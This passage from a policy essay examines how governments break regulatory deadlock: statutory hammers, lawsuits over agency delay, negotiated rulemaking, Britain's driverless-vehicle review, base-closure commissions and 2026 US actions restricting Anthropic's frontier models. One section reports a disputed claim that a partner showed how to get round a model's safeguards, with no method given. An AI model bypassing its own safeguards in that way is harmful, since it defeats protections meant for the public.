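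A hammer does not need to concern the rule itself. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1987 spending law that withheld part of the budget of certain transport offices until they issued a rule. Withholding money puts pressure on an agency without giving either camp what it wants, but it also leaves fewer resources for writing the rule.

### Why legislators seldom use hammers

Legislators often hand a subject to an agency because they can't agree on it or don't know enough about it. To write an automatic outcome into law, they have to choose that outcome themselves, which reopens the argument they were trying to avoid. A ban on burying waste is easy to describe, but a default standard for how well a driverless car must drive would need technical work that NHTSA has not finished. Voters can also blame legislators if an automatic ban closes factories, whereas legislators can scold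 an agency at a hearing if it misses a deadline.

The EPA disliked the hammers too. Porter (1986), who ran its hazardous waste programme, called them typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. Hammers are meant to be severe, since a mild default would not push anyone to act, but their severity gives the affected industry a strong reason to oppose them while the bill is still in Congress.

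Ottinger (1985), a former congressman, wrote in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984* that passing the waste amendments was "a remarkable feat" because they ran against the Reagan administration's whole approach to regulation. It helped that the public wanted action after contamination scandals forced families out of their homes at Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri.

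*A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for rules when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The majority wants to lock in its policies before it loses power. Both hammers described here, by contrast, passed under divided government. Legislators who distrust the President's officials may want something stronger than a deadline, but two laws are too few to establish a pattern.

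A legislature can also cancel an automatic outcome before it takes effect, much as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and Colorado did with its 2024 AI law. The threat of an automatic outcome works only if the side that would lose can't easily assemble a majority to cancel it.

### Suing over delay

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must finish its work "within a reasonable time" even if Congress sets no deadline. The Act also requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 1984 the D.C. Circuit set out how to judge such delays in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (*TRAC*), a case in which a consumer group wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds.

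Judges weigh six factors when deciding whether an agency has taken too long. The most important is whether the agency's timing follows a "rule of reason", which in practice mostly means how long it has taken. Judges also consider any timetable that Congress set or suggested, what other work the agency would have to put off, and whom the delay harms and how badly. They tolerate less delay when human health is at stake than when only money is. They can conclude that the agency took too long without finding that it acted in bad faith.

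In *TRAC*, the Commission had taken about five years, but the court did not order it to hurry because the Commission promised to move quickly. The year before, the same court had found OSHA's three-year delay on a workplace rule for the chemical ethylene oxide too long and given the agency 30 days to propose one. One survey of cases found that courts often stop tolerating delay after two or three years, but the results vary so much that an agency can't easily predict when it will lose.

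OSHA's rule on hexavalent chromium shows how slowly lawsuits over delay can work. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned for a rule in July 1993. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost, because the court accepted that the science was uncertain and that OSHA had other priorities. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 and won. OSHA had done little in the nine years since the petition, but it then agreed to a timetable with Public Citizen and met it, finishing the rule in February 2006.

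Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. The Tenth Circuit held in 1999 that judges must order the agency to act, because under the Administrative Procedure Act they "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld. The Ninth Circuit agrees. The D.C. Circuit treats the missed deadline as only one consideration. In 1991 it refused to order the FDA to decide a drug company's application that was past a 180-day limit, because the whole queue was late and an order would only have moved that company ahead of the others. The refusal was sensible in that case, but the same reasoning means that an agency can avoid court orders by being late with everything.

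Judges can order an agency to issue a rule but can't tell it what the rule should contain. An agency under pressure from two camps can therefore comply by issuing a narrow rule. Each camp may then sue again over the content, and the court will judge that rule on the evidence. New York City's agency issued a narrow rule to implement the hiring law, although no court had ordered it to act.

### Airport scanners and rear-view cameras

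The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made body scanners its main screening method at some airports without asking for public comments. The privacy group EPIC sued. On July 15, 2011, the D.C. Circuit held that the change affected passengers so directly that the TSA should have proposed a rule and taken comments. The court told the agency to do so promptly but let it keep using the scanners in the meantime to avoid disrupting airport security.

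The 2011 order set no deadline, and the TSA published its proposal 20 months later, in March 2013. The final rule took almost three more years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute went to court in July 2015, and that October the judges ordered the TSA to submit a schedule. The agency promised a final rule by March 3, 2016, and published it that day.

The TSA probably delayed the rule because it could keep using the scanners without one. The delay did the agency almost no harm, while passengers waited for a rule they could comment on and challenge. Opposing objections are a weaker explanation, because most of the criticism came from people who thought the scanners too intrusive, and the agency had no strong opposition on the other side to placate.

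In the rear-camera case, Congress set the deadline in a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old killed when his father accidentally backed over him. The law, which took effect on February 28, 2008, required NHTSA to issue a rule within three years that would let drivers see behind their cars. NHTSA proposed a rule in December 2010 that would in practice have required cameras. The law let the Transportation Department set a new deadline if it could not meet the old one, and the department then did so repeatedly, the last time extending the deadline to January 2, 2015.

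Safety groups and two parents sued in September 2013. NHTSA issued the final rule on March 31, 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case, so the judges never ruled on the delay. The timing is strong evidence that the lawsuit hurried the agency, because the rule came nine months before the department's latest target date. The rule was still three years late, and carmakers had until May 2018, ten years after Congress passed the law, to fit the equipment to every new vehicle.

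Conflict over the rule probably contributed to the delay, since carmakers worried about the cost and safety groups wanted the cameras soon. But the draft also spent about a year and a half under White House review, and the rule's costs were high for the number of lives it would save. NHTSA estimated that cameras would eventually prevent 58 to 69 deaths a year. Carmakers gained from the delay because they could sell cheaper cars without cameras, although many were already adding them by choice.

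### Agencies with no duty to act

Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, neither lawsuit would have succeeded if the agency had been free to do nothing. The TSA had to take comments because it had in effect already made a rule, and Congress had ordered NHTSA to write the camera rule.

Small differences in a statute's wording can decide whether an agency has to act. A statute normally creates a duty if it says an agency "shall issue" a rule, but not if it says "may issue." In 2016 the D.C. Circuit refused to make a federal agency protect river herring and shad, because the statute said only that the government "may" write a plan. In 2017 a federal court in Washington dismissed a suit over a review of environmental procedures that officials had begun after the 2010 oil spill and left unfinished for six years. The judge held that the agency had a duty to review its procedures but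 no clear duty to finish.

Judges occasionally infer a duty to act from a broader statutory instruction. The EPA agreed in 2009 to reconsider its limits on lead dust in homes but took no action for eight years. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency had to act and gave it 90 days to propose new limits. The court relied on both Congress's aim of removing lead hazards "as expeditiously as possible" and the EPA's continuing duty to update the rules. Few statutes contain instructions that strong.

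Congress had not ordered the FAA to write a drone privacy rule, or NHTSA to write a driving standard or a truck speed limiter rule, so none of the three devices would have forced the agencies to write them. A court could only have compelled the agencies to answer petitions. The D.C. Circuit has held that agencies must answer within a reasonable time even when the rule itself is optional. EPIC could have sued during the 33 months it waited for the FAA, and the truck petitioners could have sued during the more than four years they waited for NHTSA. But an agency can answer with a refusal, and judges review refusals very leniently.

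Agencies can also bind themselves by writing deadlines into their own regulations. Mastrodimos found a handful that had done so, and most courts that considered such deadlines enforced them. Officials may set these deadlines to commit a later administration to their policy, or to convince companies that a rule is coming. A later administration can still repeal the deadline, though it normally has to propose the repeal and take comments first. Self-imposed deadlines are therefore useful to officials who want a rule, but they don't address the inaction of an agency that would rather not act.

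## Negotiation, independent review and action without a new rule

Deadlines and court orders can force an agency to act, but they don't resolve the disagreement between the two camps. Other approaches try to settle it first, either by having the camps write the rule together or by referring the question to people outside the dispute. A government can also bypass the conflict by using powers it already has, as the Trump administration did with the most advanced AI models in June 2026.

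### Writing the rule together

In *negotiated rulemaking*, an agency and the groups that a rule would affect try to agree on a draft before the agency publishes it. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014), a history of the procedure, traces it to a 1979 essay by the law professor Peter Schuck. Philip Harter, a lawyer, worked out a detailed version in 1982, and Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990. The Act encourages agencies to negotiate but does not usually require it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

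An agency that wants to negotiate a rule must first judge that the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, that people can speak for each of them, and that those people are reasonably likely to agree within a fixed time. It then publishes a list of proposed committee members. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, at least one of them from the agency, and a neutral facilitator runs the meetings.

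Consensus means that every interest represented agrees, unless the committee chooses another definition. Before the talks start, the agency commits to using any consensus as the basis for its proposed rule, as far as the law allows. The usual public comment period still follows, and the agency may change the text. If someone sues, the court gives the rule no more weight than one written without negotiation. If the talks fail, the agency can write its own draft.

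That last power matters most for a stalemate. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that, in Harter's design, the agency's negotiator could tell the others what the agency would probably do without an agreement. The invented numbers used earlier show why this helps. Each camp suffers 6 points of trouble from the rule it dislikes, 1 from the rule it favours, 3.5 from a rule halfway between them and 2 from no rule. If the camps expect the agency to do nothing, neither will accept the halfway rule. If they expect it to issue either the strict or the weak rule, with equal probability, each faces an average of 3.5. The halfway rule is then no worse for either camp than failing to agree, and any trade that leaves both with less than 3.5 is better. The FAA found such a trade when it dropped the internet requirement from Remote ID, though it did so after reading comments, not through negotiation.

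The Education Department must by law negotiate most of its rules on student aid, but it can write a rule itself if the talks fail. In February 2018 a negotiating committee could not agree on when the government should cancel the loans of students whose colleges had misled them. The Department wrote its own proposal that summer and finished the rule in 2019, although the opposing sides were as far apart as ever.

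NTIA had no such power to use when the facial recognition talks failed. The talks also had no fixed membership, so those who stayed could approve a text after the privacy groups left. Under the 1990 Act's definition of consensus, that walkout would have prevented an agreement. But the definition also gives companies a veto, which they can use to keep things as they are if they are free to carry on without a rule and doubt that the agency will write one.

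### Whether negotiation saved time or prevented lawsuits

Supporters promised that negotiated rules would be quicker and end up in court less often. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises on the negotiated rules that agencies had finished by the end of 1996, which numbered only 35 out of tens of thousands of federal rules. The EPA, which had used the procedure more than most agencies, took an average of about 2.8 years to finish its negotiated rules and about 3.0 years to finish comparable ordinary ones. Opponents challenged half of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with roughly a quarter of its significant rules overall.

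Twelve rules is a small sample. Even if negotiated rules had the same one-in-four risk of litigation as the others, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about 5 percent of the time. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate. It might have picked the most contentious ones, which would make negotiation look worse than it is, but the Act steers agencies towards subjects on which agreement is likely, which would make it look better. Coglianese argues that negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who takes part and whether the final rule follows the agreement.

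In a 2000 reply, Harter disputed which rules Coglianese had counted and how he had timed them, and calculated that the EPA's negotiated rules had taken about a third less time than ordinary ones. He also argued that the number of lawsuits was misleading, since many of the challenges were narrow and the parties settled or dropped them. Harter knew the procedure better than almost anyone, but he had a stake in it. Many people regarded him as the Act's principal architect, according to FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that Harter's criticisms had no support and that the promises made for the procedure "remain unfulfilled".

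*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, by Freeman and Langbein, draws on interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated rated the rules higher, had learned more and were more satisfied with the process. The EPA helped pay for the research, and people who spend months on a committee may want to believe that it was worthwhile. Even so, participants' satisfaction has some value to an agency that fears complaints.

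The dispute is mostly about speed and lawsuits, and both sides studied rules that agencies completed, so it doesn't settle whether negotiation leads agencies to complete rules they would otherwise have dropped. Coglianese's figures are a good reason not to expect a faster rule, but a weaker reason to reject negotiation when the alternative is no rule at all.

### Britain's review of driverless vehicles

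In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to work out what rules driverless vehicles needed. This gave the question to independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, instead of leaving it to the people arguing about it. In the United States, NHTSA was then still relying on voluntary guidance, and the AV START bill was stuck in the Senate.

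The commissions consulted in three rounds. The first, in November 2018, dealt with safety checks and with who should be responsible when a computer drives. The second, in October 2019, covered driverless taxis and buses. The third, in December 2020, combined the parts into a single proposed system, so that people could object to the whole after seeing how the commissions had answered their earlier objections. The final report, with 75 recommendations, appeared in January 2022. The British process took more than three years, whereas AV START's sponsors had given the trial lawyers a few days to read a new draft.

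The hardest question was who answers for a crash. Suppose a car driving itself runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A 2018 law already required the car's insurer to compensate the cyclist and let the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. But the criminal law still assumed a human driver. The commissions proposed that the person in the driving seat, whom they called the *user-in-charge*, should not face prosecution for how the car drove itself. The company that submitted the vehicle for approval would answer to a regulator, which could fine it, order changes or withdraw the approval. The user would become responsible again once the car had asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so. If a vehicle had nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator would take on duties such as responding to breakdowns.

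This gave each camp something it needed. Companies could say that their customers would not go to prison for a computer's mistake. Safety groups and insurers had worried that firms would pass off driver assistance as self-driving. They got a government test of whether a car could drive itself safely without a human watching the road, and a ban on marketing a car as self-driving unless it had passed. Companies that hid safety information from the regulator could face prosecution. The commissions left politicians to decide how safe a driverless car had to be, because they considered that a political question and not a legal one.

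Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, about six months after the government introduced the bill. The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Most of its provisions need further regulations to take effect, which the government plans to complete in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government brought forward a permit scheme for small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

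The review deserves only some of the credit. Companies could test driverless cars in Britain with a safety driver, but they could not easily sell a service without one, so they wanted a law and had reason to accept its duties. Britain also had no equivalent of the American dispute over state and federal power. The process has been slow, and will have taken about nine years if the government keeps to its timetable. Companies and safety groups can still fight over the regulations that define what "careful and competent" means in practice. A review like this also can't bind anyone, and governments have carried out only about two thirds of the Law Commission's reports, in whole or in part.

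### Closing military bases

The recommendations of the American commissions on closing military bases were binding by default. By the 1980s the armed forces had more bases than they needed, but each one supported jobs in some legislator's district. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the effects before closing a large base. This gave local members of Congress time to organise opposition, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

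Congress ended the deadlock with a commission in 1988 and a more detailed procedure in 1990. Under the 1990 procedure, the Defense Secretary used published criteria to draw up a list of bases to close. An independent commission held hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The President then had to accept or reject the whole list, though he could send it back once for changes. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list within 45 days. The President could veto that resolution.

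Suppose the list closes bases in 40 of the 435 House districts. If Congress voted on one base at a time, the 40 members could agree to protect each other's bases, and other members would help them in case their own bases were listed later. With a single vote on the whole list, the other 395 members have little to lose by letting it pass, and none of the 40 can save one base by trading votes. The 40 can also vote against the list, tell constituents they fought it, and blame the commission when they lose. Officials' wish to avoid blame, which elsewhere encourages inaction, made it easier to close bases.

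All five lists from 1988 to 2005 took effect, and the first four closed 97 major bases. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the fifth list. But the process depended on trust that the list was fair. Many Republicans thought President Clinton had interfered in 1995 to protect jobs in California and Texas, and Congress did not authorise another round for six years. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $21 billion, and Congress turned down later requests for another.

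The design suited this problem because most members agreed on the aim of saving money on unneeded bases and disagreed only about who should bear the loss. When camps dispute how strict a rule should be, they disagree about the aim itself, and they would probably fight as hard over the commission's instructions and membership as over the rule. But a vote on a whole package can still help where each camp wants one part of it, as with the pending bill on driverless trucks.

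### The June 2026 order on frontier AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems available) that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration had promised not to burden AI companies with regulation, but Mythos could help hackers.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those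 partners. The order also disclaimed any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The order therefore provided the review that supporters of oversight wanted, while promising not to create the licensing system that others feared. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reports that some welcomed this as a cautious step, but argues that the order continued the administration's habit of relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

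### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, the government used other means. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

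The two sides disagree about why. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because the letter gave no details of the danger.

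The government eased the ban in late June and chose which companies could have access, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and it received approval for a wider release in early July.

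Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that all this amounts to *de facto licensing*, meaning that companies need the government's permission in practice although no law requires it. He made this case in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. There he asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders could not answer because the administration had not published the framework, which it finished in August.

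OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence for Conner's view. Two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor, it delayed a planned general release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". But OpenAI was already showing the government its plans and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. A licensing system also normally applies the same test to every applicant. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That looks more like a power officials use when they choose to than a licensing system.

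### What the government gained and lost by acting without a rule

Speed was the clear advantage. An ordinary rulemaking would have taken months, during which anyone with the method could have kept using it. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. If Sacks's account is right, an 18-day shutdown was a reasonable way to stop a serious threat, but if Anthropic's is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a flaw that other models shared.

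Public comments might have shown which account was right, and they would almost certainly have improved the order. Anthropic could have explained that a ban on foreigners would in practice be a ban on everyone. Researchers could have pointed out that the order locked out foreign employees who were among the people best placed to fix the flaw. The government could also have acted quickly and taken comments afterward, as agencies do with interim final rules.

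The legal basis was also weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using a model may not count as an export, and export controls apply only to exports. Under the rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner is an export, even on American soil. But a person who uses Fable receives answers and never sees the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release on its own, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that users can copy a model through *distillation*, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But under the rules, giving a foreigner a finished program is not a release of its original code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work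 that code out from the program.

The letter relied in part on a provision about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to every foreign national. Rozenshtein considered the legal theory plausible for the weights, and perhaps for dangerous answers, but doubtful for a ban on all use. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, a bill it would hardly have needed if existing law already covered such access. The administration had also weakened its position in 2025 by dropping a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list.

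A court might have rejected the letter, but the 2018 export control law exempts decisions like this one from the ordinary requirements for public comment and from most of the usual judicial review. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that a model and its answers are information that the government may not restrict in this way. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to stop. An agency that acts and then quickly retreats can use a doubtful power without a court deciding whether it has that power, and can threaten to use it again.

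Other actions taken without a rule had a firmer legal basis. The FTC's order against Rite Aid and NHTSA's order on crash reports relied on powers the agencies had long used for similar purposes. Both orders were public, so other companies could see what the government expected, whereas Commerce's letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that an administration unwilling to write broader safety rules may have no option but to issue one-off, private directives like Commerce's.

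Secrecy also affected who gained. Large developers had seen the framework, while developers of open-source models, whose systems anyone can download, had mostly been left out, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In a normal rulemaking, the smaller developers would have read the draft at the same time as everyone else. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and in October two Democratic senators asked officials how far industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

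The public record does not show that officials avoided a rule because they feared objections from both sides. Urgency better explains the June letter, and the administration's general preference for discretion better explains the framework. Conflict may still help explain why Congress had not given officials clearer power.

Anthropic itself had called for such a power, in a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the President restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A July commentary in War on the Rocks argued that unpredictable shutdowns would push customers towards cheaper Chinese models, and that the country needs the kind of body the June order was written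 to avoid. A company, its critics and national security analysts rarely want the same thing from a regulator, but agreeing that the government should have a power does not settle how dangerous a model must be before officials may use it.

For now, the arrangement depends on the people who run it. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety was cancelled by the next administration on its first day. A later President could cancel the 2026 order as quickly, or keep it and change the framework under it. As long as the framework's text stays secret, the public might not know it had changed.
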